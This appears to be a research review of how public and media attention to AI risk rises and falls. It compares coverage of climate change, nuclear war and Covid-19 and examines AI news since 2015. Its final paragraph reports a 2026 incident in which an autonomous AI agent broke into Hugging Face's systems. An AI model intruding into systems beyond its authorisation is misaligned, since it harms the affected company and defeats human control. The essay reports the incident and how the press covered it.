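A dispute about AI involves the same distinction. In 2023, after prominent researchers and executives warned that AI might cause human extinction, critics objected that the warnings distracted people from harms AI was already causing. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public assesses risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called for serious discussion of actual risks. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that putting hypothetical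 harms first would divert resources and legislators' attention.

The charge that alarm about extinction distracts from AI's present harms assumes that the two compete for the same limited attention, which may not be true. Someone who becomes alarmed about extinction could instead spend less time on climate change or football, or could become more interested in everything that might go wrong with AI.

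*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments, for which the researchers recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data. They recruited 10,800 people in February, May and June 2024, mostly in the United States, with 1,500 in the UK. One group read five headlines with short introductory texts about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate dangers or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

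The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase was not significant after correcting for the testing of many hypotheses. In the third study, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

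One result suggested that reading about extinction might distract people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (adjusted p = 0.051). The third study, with 4,800 participants, found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero.

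The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or job losses. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, goes further and treats the distraction claim as untrue. But the critics were largely complaining about attention, and Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions. Their participants read whatever the researchers gave them, so the experiments can't show whether stories about extinction push other AI stories out of the news. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

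Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, looked for distraction in what people searched for on Google from January 2022 onwards. In simplified form, his regression was

searches for a topic = a + b × searches for AI existential risk + c × searches for AI in general + error

The equation has to include general interest in AI because a new chatbot can send people searching for every AI topic at once. The key number is *b*, measured in standard deviations. It would be negative if talk of extinction drew people away from a topic.

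For copyright, *b* was −0.3 (95% confidence interval −0.4 to −0.1), and for the Algorithmic Justice League it was +0.3 (+0.1 to +0.5). A change of 0.3 standard deviations is modest, enough to lift a topic from the middle of its range to the 62nd percentile. Grunewald couldn't distinguish the effect from zero for ten of the 14 topics, people and organisations he examined.

He called this weak evidence. The regression measures cause and effect only if nothing else drives both kinds of search, and he said the model was inaccurate because it probably left out such factors. A news story about regulation, for example, might lead people to search for both extinction and algorithmic bias. Copyright is also a poor test, because most of the subject has nothing to do with AI. Searches for it rose by 1.3 standard deviations after extinction became prominent, so any distraction was much smaller than whatever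 was increasing interest.

Grunewald also looked at politics, where the results were mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit the following month, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, which he counted as some evidence of crowding out.

### Concrete harms against extinction

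People may worry about both extinction and present harms from AI, yet stay more interested in one than the other. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that warnings about extinction fail for psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of death. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of very rapid AI progress seem unrealistic to them. They also engage more with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. All three claims rest on research into other subjects, and the paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to messages about AI.

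In an October 2025 message test, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. They saw four at a time and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Each person did this 15 times, seeing each message about three times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth of the six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

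This method forces a choice, so it shows which of the 18 messages people prefer, but not how strong any of them is. Three messages are also a small sample for each theme. A single unpopular message about an AI therapist sharply lowered the mental health average, and an unusually bad or good message about extinction could have shifted that theme's average too. Finally, people predicted their own behaviour, and nobody counted how many signed a petition.

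Polls that ask about each danger separately find similar levels of concern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites surveys in which around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI, and its own five-country survey found 57% concerned about AI's effect on jobs. The questions differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that extinction can worry people and ranks below other dangers mainly when they have to choose which to act on first.

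Concrete harms may also fail to prompt political action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the risk with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A worker who responds to AI by taking an evening course is paying attention to it, but may never write to a politician.

The paper also has to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, raised concern about a danger that could kill almost everyone. Its answer is that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many people still remembered the Second World War, so nuclear war was not abstract to them. If so, people can be made to care about extinction, and the subject may attract more attention once an AI accident gives them something to picture.

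A small study shows that some audiences do respond to the bluntest warnings about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at Harvard University before and after a talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title *From Catastrophic to Concrete* had singled out as likely to trigger people's defences against thoughts of death. Among the 89 attendees who completed both surveys, the median estimated probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who thought reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

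The participants had chosen to spend time on the subject and were already far more worried than the public, and there was no comparison group. The event shows that a long discussion can persuade people who come to hear it, but campaigners face the harder problem that most people will not come.

### One exposure and months of news

At the event, 60% of attendees who knew little about the subject beforehand raised their estimate of the risk, and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. These results would be expected if an argument has most of its effect the first time people encounter it and repetition adds little. But the experts may also have had firmer opinions for other reasons, such as knowing the counterarguments.

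Experiments that repeat a message to the same people provide more direct evidence. In 1979, John Cacioppo and Richard Petty played students a persuasive message one, three or five times in a row. Agreement was higher after three plays than after one, but fell after five. Repeating an identical recording is a harsh test, because news about AI brings new events and new speakers, and days pass between stories.

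Evensen and colleagues studied exposure to ordinary news, though not in an experiment. They asked people whether they had read or heard about six climate subjects over the previous year, including the wildfires, melting glaciers and protests. They found no significant correlation between having heard about any of the six and a change in how serious people thought climate change was. The pandemic may have hidden an effect, and a yes-or-no question can't distinguish people who saw one report from people who saw fifty.

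Most of the evidence on AI comes from single-session studies. Hoes and Gilardi's participants read five short texts and gave their opinions in the same survey. Their ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe rose by roughly a quarter of a point. Repeated exposure can't keep adding that much, because thirty such increases would total more than seven points on a scale with a four-point range. The effect might have faded by the next morning, grown if friends had begun to talk about the same story, or reversed if months of warnings had passed without a disaster.

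Survey participants have to keep reading or leave the survey, whereas newspaper readers can skip a story. An article may therefore persuade everyone who reads it in an experiment but have almost no effect in a newspaper, because few people open it. Measuring saturation would require an experiment that sends people different amounts of AI news for several months and records both what they open and what they believe. If their opinions kept shifting while they opened fewer articles, they would be losing interest in the news without becoming harder to persuade.

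## How attention to climate change, nuclear war and Covid-19 rose and fell

Experiments rarely follow people for more than a few months, but attention to a danger can rise and fall over decades. The records for climate change, nuclear war and Covid-19 are long enough to compare attention with the danger itself. The climate and Covid-19 records are mostly counts of news articles, while the nuclear record comes mostly from opinion polls.

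### Climate change

In *Has the latest climate change issue-attention cycle peaked?*, Hulme (2022) lists four waves of media attention to climate change, at least in Western countries, and links none of them to a hurricane or heatwave. The first ran from 1989 to 1991, around the end of the Cold War and the emergence of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The second built up from 2006 to the Copenhagen summit of 2009, and a shorter third wave accompanied the Paris Agreement in 2015–16. The fourth, from 2019 to 2021, came with new protest movements, a new round of IPCC reports and the Glasgow summit.

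The longest worldwide count of articles that mention "climate change" or "global warming" starts in 2004. It peaked in 2021 and had fallen 38% by 2025, according to the Media and Climate Change Observatory's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025). Over those four years, atmospheric carbon dioxide kept rising, to its highest concentration in 14 million years. The year 2025 was also the third warmest on record, according to CU Boulder Today's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026). If carbon dioxide is the measure of importance, climate change became more important while media attention to it fell.

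The decline has continued. *Windfall war profits* (2026), from the Media and Climate Change Observatory, reports that coverage over the first eight months of 2026 was 25% lower than in the same months of 2025. If that gap lasted all year, the total for 2026 would be less than half that of 2021. The gap may not last, because coverage recovered during a summer of record heat and drought. In August, worldwide coverage was only 2% lower than a year earlier, and coverage in the European Union was 33% higher.

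So far, the low point after 2021 is higher than the previous one. The 2025 count ranks tenth out of 22 years, above every year from 2010 to 2018. But it is lower than in 2007, 2008 or 2009, so newspapers mentioned climate change less than they had before the Copenhagen summit, despite some 16 more years of warming. Another 25% fall could erase much of the gain over the 2010s.

Report Earth's *The worrying question about climate journalism right now* (2025), by the journalist Chris Mooney, gives several reasons to be careful with these raw counts. Newspapers may be publishing fewer articles of every kind. Journalists may write about "net zero" or clean energy without using either search term. The 2021 peak may have been unusually high, because the pandemic had delayed the Glasgow summit by a year.

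Measuring climate coverage as a share of all news avoids the problem of shrinking newspapers. Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026) reports that 2.4% of American online news pieces contained "climate change" in 2021 and 1.3% in 2025, a fall of nearly half. Changing vocabulary is harder to rule out as an explanation. A member of the Observatory's team, commenting on Mooney's article, said that adding terms such as "climate crisis" changed the Spanish count by 11.9% between 2000 and 2024. That is small compared with a 38% fall, but vocabulary could have changed faster in recent years.

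Political conflict seems to hold attention longer than disasters do. *Climate Denial Fuels Climate Change Discussions More Than Local Climate-Related Disasters* (Shah, Seraj and Pennebaker, 2021) examined 4.4 million comments in the Reddit forums of six American cities that had each had a hurricane, wildfire, blizzard or heatwave. In the month of a local disaster, 0.25% of comments mentioned climate change, and the share fell back close to its usual level within two months. In the month of Donald Trump's election in 2016, the share was 0.31%, and it stayed above its usual level for up to four months. The differences are small, and the one between 0.25% and 0.31% was not statistically significant. Attention did last significantly longer after the election, but this finding rests on a single election of an unusually divisive politician.

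Comparisons between countries also point to politics. Industrialised countries more vulnerable to climate change did not cover it more, according to research by Mike Schäfer and colleagues summarised in the European Journalism Observatory's *Climate Change Coverage*. In emerging and developing countries, coverage matched vulnerability to some extent. The team concluded that politics drove coverage, rather than weather or new scientific findings.

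If so, politicians can also end a wave of attention by withdrawing. The Trump administration sent no representatives to the November 2025 climate conference in Brazil. These conferences usually produce a yearly peak in coverage, but Mooney counted only 362 climate articles in five leading American newspapers that month, fewer than in any other month of 2025 except May. Worldwide, coverage rose slightly.

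Mooney attributes part of the decline to fatigue. Max Boykoff, who leads the Observatory, told CU Boulder Today that editors may sense readers are tired of the subject, but he also blamed newsroom cuts and the volume of news from the Trump administration. Lee (2026), in *Media Shied Away From Climate Coverage in 2025 Despite Increased Reader Interest*, reports that readers became more interested as coverage fell. If that is right, the drop in the newspaper count reflects editors pulling back from the subject, and reader fatigue may have had little to do with it.

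### Nuclear war

The Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Attitudes toward the most important problem facing the country* collects answers to Gallup's open-ended question from 1982 to 1997. Respondents could name more than one problem.

| Poll | War, nuclear war or international tensions | Unemployment | Drugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 1982 | 3% | 61% | not reported |
| October 1983 | 14% | 41% | not reported |
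| February 1984 | 11% | 29% | not reported |
| January 1985 | 27% | 20% | 2% |
| April 1987 | 23% | 13% | 11% |
| September 1988 | 5% | 9% | 11% |
| November 1989 | 1% | 3% | 38% |

Many Americans already saw a danger of nuclear war before the rise from 3% to 27% between 1982 and 1985. TIME's *America's Fretful Mood* reported in late 1981, almost a year into Ronald Reagan's presidency, that 63% saw a real chance of nuclear war somewhere in the world within five years. But they also had a recession to worry about. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Expects Healthier Economy* (1985) reported that people were turning to the nuclear threat as their concern about unemployment waned, which is what we would expect from a zero-sum agenda.

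Crowding out explains the fall less well. Drugs later became the most frequently named problem, but they stayed at 11% between April 1987 and September 1988, while the war category fell 18 points. Better relations between the superpowers are a likelier cause. The Los Angeles Times' *Fear of Military Threats Plummets but Nation Worries About Japan* reported a Gallup poll which found that by 1989 Americans believed tensions with the Soviet Union were at their lowest since the Cold War began.

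Attention to war fell much further than the danger people perceived. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993) cites Gallup polls in which 52% of Americans at the end of 1983, and 29% in 1989, put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher. That share fell by less than half, while mentions of war as a top problem nearly vanished. Asking people to name top problems exaggerates such falls, because a danger that slips from third to sixth among someone's concerns disappears from the answers. The answer category is also broad. In January 1986, 30% of Americans named international tensions, but only 11% specified nuclear war and the arms race, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986).

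The same polls allow a rough check on the effect of *The Day After*, a film that more than 100 million people watched in November 1983, according to The Nation's *It's Time to Face Up to Our Nuclear Reality*. The war category stood at 14% the month before and 11% three months after. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies of American opinion, many of them about the film. People thought more about nuclear war after the broadcast, including people who hadn't watched it, so the publicity probably mattered more than the film. The effect faded after several weeks, and studies repeatedly found no change in views on arms control or defence spending.

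Fiske also found that Americans' beliefs about nuclear war had changed little in four decades, although the weapons had become far more powerful and much faster to deliver. People thought a nuclear war would be horrific but was fairly unlikely, and they seldom worried about it. The one exception was that the share who rated their own chances of survival as poor rose from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% in the early 1980s.

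Changes in nuclear arsenals since the Cold War give a mixed picture of the danger. The number of warheads worldwide fell from more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,187 at the start of 2026 (L'Orient Today, *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*, 2026). But the number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running (Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow*, 2026), and all nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their weapons (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026).

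The public has paid little attention to this slow build-up. The FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016) described the threat as growing and looked for ways to make Americans see it as pressing. Governments were slow too. In 2024, the United Nations General Assembly approved a study on nuclear war that will be the organisation's first since the 1980s (Mian, 2026).

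People reacted more strongly to an open crisis. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the share of Americans concerned about a Russian nuclear attack on the United States rose from 60% to 71% in a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2022). This figure measures concern rather than salience, but attention to nuclear war has tended to follow relations between governments more than the number and power of the weapons.

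### Covid-19

Covid-19 took up a far larger share of the news than climate change ever has. *Infoveillance of the Croatian Online Media During the COVID-19 Pandemic* examined eight Croatian news sites from February 2020 to January 2021. About 57% of their articles related to Covid-19, and the share was at least 44% on every site. Climate Matters' *Addressing Misconceptions About News Media Coverage of Climate Change* reports that climate change accounted for well below 3% of all articles in the American outlets it examined and below 2% in the German ones. If there is a ceiling on a subject's share of the news, it is far above the level at which climate coverage began to fall.

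Studies differ on whether Covid-19 coverage kept pace with the disease. *Agenda-Setting for COVID-19*, an analysis of economic news around the world, found that coverage rose and fell with the number of positive cases. But *COVID-19 media coverage decreasing despite deepening crisis* reported that coverage had declined since the "initial flurry" of early 2020, while the virus continued to spread rapidly.

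Coverage can rise and fall with an epidemic and still shrink relative to the number of cases. Suppose a first wave of 1,000 cases a day brings 100 stories a day. Coverage drops to 40 stories a day in the lull that follows, then climbs to 80 when a second wave reaches 5,000 cases a day. The second peak in coverage is lower than the first, and the number of stories per case has fallen by 84%.

In the interviews in *A topic among others*, Finnish journalists said newsrooms at first raced each other to publish the daily Covid-19 infection figures. Later, editors at one tabloid forgot to tell staff whose job it was to publish them, and a reporter there could no longer remember when the paper had last done so.

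Newspapers wrote fewer stories per infection partly out of boredom, but also because an infection meant less than it had a year before. The omicron variant, which appeared in late 2021, spread fast but seemed less deadly. Infections are therefore a poor measure of importance in the later waves, and comparing coverage with deaths would be a fairer test of whether the press lost interest too soon.

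British newspaper coverage of mpox, a smaller outbreak than Covid-19, fell before cases peaked. *Representations of mpox in UK news media during the 2022 outbreak* found 468 articles about the viral disease in five newspaper titles between May and December. Almost half, 223, appeared in May, and coverage fell by about 50% in June. Cases peaked in July. Reporters may have lost interest once mpox was no longer new, or may have decided that it threatened few of their readers.

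### How far AI resembles these cases

Climate change is the only one of these three dangers that clearly lost attention while it was getting worse. Attention to nuclear war collapsed when the superpowers stopped threatening each other, and attention to Covid-19 faded partly because the disease became less deadly. The record is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems that people tire of any grave danger, even one that is growing.

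AI has also had more coverage than climate change had even at its peak. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched more than 1,600 English-language news outlets and found that AI stayed at around 10% of coverage from January 2025 to June 2026. But a search for "AI" also finds reviews of new phones and reports on share prices. Counting those as attention to AI's risks is like counting every story about energy as a story about climate change. Coverage of the risks could fall unnoticed if product news kept the total steady.

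People can also see technical progress in AI for themselves, because this year's chatbot does work that last year's could not, though seeing this may not make them think about the dangers. By contrast, nobody outside the armed forces could try out a more accurate nuclear missile, and by Fiske's account four decades of such improvements hardly changed what people believed.

Much of the harm that people fear from AI has not happened, which makes it more like nuclear war than Covid-19. Polls from the 1980s show that a future catastrophe can become one of the country's most frequently named problems even when it has killed no one. But the threat of nuclear war came from a hostile government. Shah and colleagues suggest that people respond quickly to threats from other people and slowly to impersonal ones, which would help explain why an election kept climate change in conversation longer than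 a hurricane did. By that reasoning, a conflict between identifiable opponents, such as a government and an AI company, would hold attention longer than a rise in AI capabilities.

The choice of cases also biases the comparison. Climate change, nuclear war and Covid-19 are familiar examples because each got enormous attention at some point. Equally serious dangers that never got such attention are missing, so these histories are better evidence of how attention fades than of how likely a grave danger is to attract it.

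## How news and social-media coverage of AI rises and falls

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen found in *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) that leading American newspapers published very little about AI until about 2015. They counted articles from 2010 to 2024 in the online editions of the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, including only those that the ProQuest database lists with AI as a main subject. Coverage rose steadily from around 2016, peaked in 2019, declined unevenly, and then surged in 2023 after the launch of ChatGPT.

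The decline suggests that coverage does not always follow importance. OpenAI released GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, in 2020, while these newspapers were writing less about AI. The decline also misled people at the time. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites an earlier study that found coverage in English-language quality media falling after 2018 and suggested that the hype had peaked that year. By 2023, coverage had risen enough to disprove any claim made in 2021 that the press was saturated.

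A broader count of news articles has no such dip. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) describes a continuous rise since the early 2010s, based on a search for "artificial intelligence" in every publication in the Factiva news archive. The search finds any article with the phrase, so a report on a bank's results that mentions AI once counts as much as a profile of an AI laboratory. Passing mentions may have kept increasing while the leading American papers ran fewer articles about AI itself.

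In Germany, coverage of AI fell when Covid-19 arrived. *Everything, but hardly any science fiction* (Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski, 2022) is based on almost 5,000 articles from the country's largest print and online outlets and from specialist technology media. Each article had "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in its title or opening paragraph.

| Quarter | National media | Regional media | Specialist media | Total |
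| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–March 2018 | 79 | 67 | 48 | 194 |
| January–March 2019 | 156 | 216 | 63 | 435 |
| January–March 2020 | 167 | 109 | 82 | 358 |
| October–December 2020 | 123 | 47 | 61 | 231 |
| April–June 2021 | 180 | 129 | 64 | 373 |

The 2019 peak followed the German government's publication of an AI strategy, and the recovery in 2021 coincided with the European Union's proposal for an AI Act. In between, the pandemic pushed coverage most of the way back to its early 2018 level. Regional newspapers cut their AI coverage to less than a quarter of its peak, while coverage in specialist media changed much less. Limited space would produce this pattern, because regional papers had to make room for pandemic news, while computer magazines mostly did not. People who relied on a local paper saw very little news about AI, though it was still available to anyone who looked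 for it.

### The jump after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues measured how news coverage of AI changed after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. They used Google to search 18 of the world's most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and the Times of India, for "AI", "ChatGPT" and "Machine Learning". Together, the sites published an average of 132 matching articles a month in the six months before the launch and 842 a month in the six months after. The paper's summary gives the rise as tenfold, but these averages give a factor of 6.4.

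Google may give more weight to recent pages, which would exaggerate the growth in coverage. The growth was still broad. Forbes, which had covered AI more than any other site, increased its output more than sixfold, and Fox News had published only about 1% of its AI articles before the launch. The average number of mentions of AI per article also rose from 8.8 to 11.8, so AI was probably the main subject more often.

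Coverage since then has fluctuated at a high level. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* examined 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, or about 1,700 a month. The number rose in October and January, which the study links to major AI developments, and declined gradually towards the middle of 2025. *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* found that the share of articles mentioning "AI" stayed at around 10% from January 2025 to June 2026. These results are compatible because the first study counted only headlines, and because a share can hold steady while the total number of articles falls.

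Much of that 10% is unlikely to be about AI. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, downloaded 48,201 articles containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence" from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. They used a language model to name each article's three central topics and kept only the 8,924 articles (19%) that had AI among them. Some of the others had matched the search because they mentioned Air India.

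If the proportion were the same elsewhere, articles about AI would make up about 2% of English-language news, not 10%. The proportion may well differ, and counts of climate coverage also include passing mentions, so this doesn't show that AI gets less coverage than climate change. But estimates of how much AI news there is can differ fivefold depending on how they define it.

### The burst of spring 2023

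Coverage of AI's dangers surged in spring 2023, when five events took place within eleven weeks. On 14 March, OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model than the one that first powered ChatGPT. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems, and more than a thousand people soon signed it. At the end of the month, Time printed an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for two decades. He argued that six months was far too little and that governments should halt large training runs indefinitely.

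At the beginning of May, newspapers reported that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists whose work underlies modern AI, had left Google and was warning of its dangers. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released a 22-word statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* called it the starkest of the warnings. In June, Time put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover with the letters A and I highlighted, as Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* recalls.

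Each event made the same basic warning new again by adding something the previous one lacked: a product, then a petition, a more extreme demand, a famous defector, and finally the companies' own leaders.

Few articles, however, were about existential risk. In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched the Nexis news archive on 8 June for articles mentioning both AI and "existential risk". She found just over 2,000 in English since 2005, with a clear rise from around 2017, and only about 200 in British newspapers. By comparison, the 18 sites that Ryazanov and colleagues followed published some 5,000 articles mentioning AI in just the six months after ChatGPT's launch. Nerlich's search missed articles that only used terms such as "extinction" or "the end of humanity", so her count is too low, but probably not by enough to make existential risk a large part of AI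 news.

The general tone changed more. Ryazanov and colleagues used software to label the situations described in sentences about AI, such as a warning or a crime. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT's launch. Because the total number of articles also grew sharply, the number with such a label rose from about 50 a month to about 380. The share of labels that marked a warning tripled.

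Two people also read 400 randomly chosen sentences that had a danger-related label, half from before the launch and half from after it. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Many of the additional dangers were ordinary ones, such as fraud, phishing and cheating on exams, rather than extinction. Vague references to "AI risks" also about doubled.

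### How quickly the warnings receded

By the autumn, other dangers were more prominent in the headlines than advanced AI. *10 Graphs about Sentiments in AI News Coverage* (2024) analysed 10,000 AI headlines from May to November 2023. Among those about safety and risk, the main subjects were ethical problems, job losses and misuse, ahead of advanced AI. Advanced AI was still the most common subject of the frightening headlines. Negative headlines surged in the first week of July, but mostly over misinformation and ethics. Overall AI coverage rose from September, so editors had not lost interest in the technology.

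A year later, existential risk had no theme of its own in *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*. An automatic sorting of its headlines produced five groups:

- the future and social change
- health care and business
- education, research and governance
- shares and investment
- market forecasts

Only 5.1% of the headlines were negative in tone. This method identifies large themes and can include a small one in a broader category such as social change, so extinction had not necessarily disappeared as a topic.

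These studies used different outlets and methods, and none tracked coverage of existential risk month by month. They date the decline to within a few months of June 2023, but they can't show whether coverage of extinction fell by half or by nine tenths, or whether it settled above its level before ChatGPT. Repeating Nerlich's search for each month since then and dividing the results by the total number of AI articles would answer both questions.

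Coverage of other dangers also rises and falls. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts press reports of harm from AI into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. Some themes make up a growing share of the reports, some a shrinking share, and some return at intervals. A theme's share can fall even while the number of reports about it rises.

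### Why single stories fade online

A story can rise and fall online within a day. In Wu and Huberman's model of the website Digg, a story's votes multiply at a rate that shrinks as its novelty wears off. Suppose a story about a new chatbot starts with 100 votes and its novelty halves every hour, so that its votes grow by 100% in the first hour, 50% in the second, 25% in the third and so on. It would have 448 votes after five hours and never get past about 477. If its novelty didn't fade, its votes would keep doubling every hour and reach 3,200 after five hours.

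Growth in the first hours also matters far more than growth later. If the story starts out growing 50% faster, by 150% in an hour instead of 100%, and novelty fades just as fast, it ends with about 857 votes, which is 80% more. Two reports on equally important research can therefore get very different amounts of attention because a well-known account shared one of them early.

Ranking systems add a decay of their own. Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, divides a story's votes by a power of its age. A widely quoted version of the formula is

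score = (votes − 1) ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8

A two-hour-old story with 51 votes scores about 4.1. To have the same score at ten hours old, it would need about 362 votes. Most stories can't gain votes that fast, so they drop down the page and fewer people see them, which slows their voting further. Feeds that choose posts for each user, as on TikTok or YouTube, can instead revive an old video.

Whole topics also fade, and they do so faster than they used to. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found that leading hashtags spent less time at the top of Twitter and that the popularity of topics rose and fell more steeply from year to year. They saw similar acceleration in cinema ticket sales and in phrases in books, but not in Wikipedia, which people use more for information than for news. They attribute the acceleration to people producing and consuming content faster, so that each topic loses its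 appeal sooner. For AI, this would mean more frequent and sharper peaks in attention, with no change in the average level.

Journalists also follow social media, which can increase a peak in coverage. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, Charlie Warzel, a technology writer at The Atlantic, describes a "swarming effect" in which reporters see a subject fill their feeds, assume that everyone is talking about it, and write about it too. In the same article, journalism professor Marisa Porto says that companies such as Google and Meta can influence public discussion by changing what their sites show, and that newsrooms under commercial pressure respond with fast, similar stories. If both are right, a burst of AI articles may begin with a few thousand users of one platform and reach readers who never use it.

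### Who prompts the coverage

Companies prompt much of the news about AI. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen and Nielsen for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, examined eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nielsen reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that nearly 60% of the articles were tied to the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. Industry also supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as universities did.

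The number of AI articles therefore partly reflects how often companies make announcements. A firm that releases four small updates in a year gives editors more occasions to write than a firm that releases one large advance. Porto complains that reporters seldom return to ask whether a product worked or whether anybody adopted it. Readers would learn more about AI's importance from such follow-ups, but no press release prompts reporters to write them.

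The industry remained prominent in coverage after 2018. Zai and colleagues compared newspaper coverage of AI in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States from November 2020 to November 2022. Business people and scientists were prominent among the people whose views appeared. Arguments about progress and the economy dominated, while ethics got little space. Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and the heads of technology companies were among the names that appeared most in the headlines of 2024–25.

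An article's tone also varies with the people it quotes. Vicsek and colleagues had students code 208 articles about AI published in the three American newspapers from July 2021 to June 2022. Benefits predominated in 46% of the articles and drawbacks in 37%. Benefits predominated in 71% of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product under discussion, and in 12% of those that quoted nobody with such a stake. Journalists probably choose different sources for different stories, so the quotations may reflect the tone as much as create it.

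Tone also varies by region, for reasons that have little to do with AI. In Piper and Pearman's data, an article about AI had an estimated 33% chance of being negative in North America and a 13% to 15% chance in the other regions. But articles on other subjects in the same North American newspapers were even more likely to be negative, at 41%. North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, though the gap shrank to 5 points once the analysis accounted for their more negative tone. A negative North American article about AI is therefore weak evidence that its editors think AI is especially dangerous.

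### Hype and caution

According to Straight Arrow's summary of his argument, media researcher Felix Simon describes AI news as a hype cycle. A new technology prompts extravagant promises, and the media divide into utopian and dystopian camps. After some months, more balanced reporting appears, and interest falls until the next technology arrives.

By contrast, Vicsek and colleagues found that most of their 208 articles contained no grandiose language about AI, and that disappointment with it was more common than hype. More than half mentioned AI's shortcomings. Only five mentioned fears of mass unemployment, and few discussed a threat to humanity's existence. Ninety per cent focused on the present, mostly on products already in use.

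The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because those articles were published in the trough between the peaks of 2019 and 2023, when Simon's account predicts sober reporting. Testing his account would require coding articles the same way before, during and after a peak. The research on ChatGPT's first months gives some support to his dystopian phase, since warnings multiplied. CJR's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, which reviews those months, also criticizes alarmist headlines.

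A study examined AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, before and after ChatGPT's launch. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, the coverage showed fascination with systems like ChatGPT but also much uncertainty about where AI was heading. The newspapers often presented AI as unavoidable while leaving its consequences open, and all three compared it to nuclear weapons or climate change. João Magalhães, one of the two researchers, argues that presenting AI as inevitable served the interests of the big technology companies, and that newspapers could have given more space to people who call for radical resistance to the technology's development and rollout.

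Readers who learn that AI may be dangerous and that nobody can stop it may lose interest in the subject, because they can do little with the information. The study examined only newspapers, so whether readers react this way is an open question.

### Events of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. *AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026) reports that the media-measurement firm CARMA analysed 3,481 articles published between July and September by 500 leading outlets in 44 markets. CARMA found that the press first covered the accident as a cybersecurity story and later as a story about systems beyond human control.

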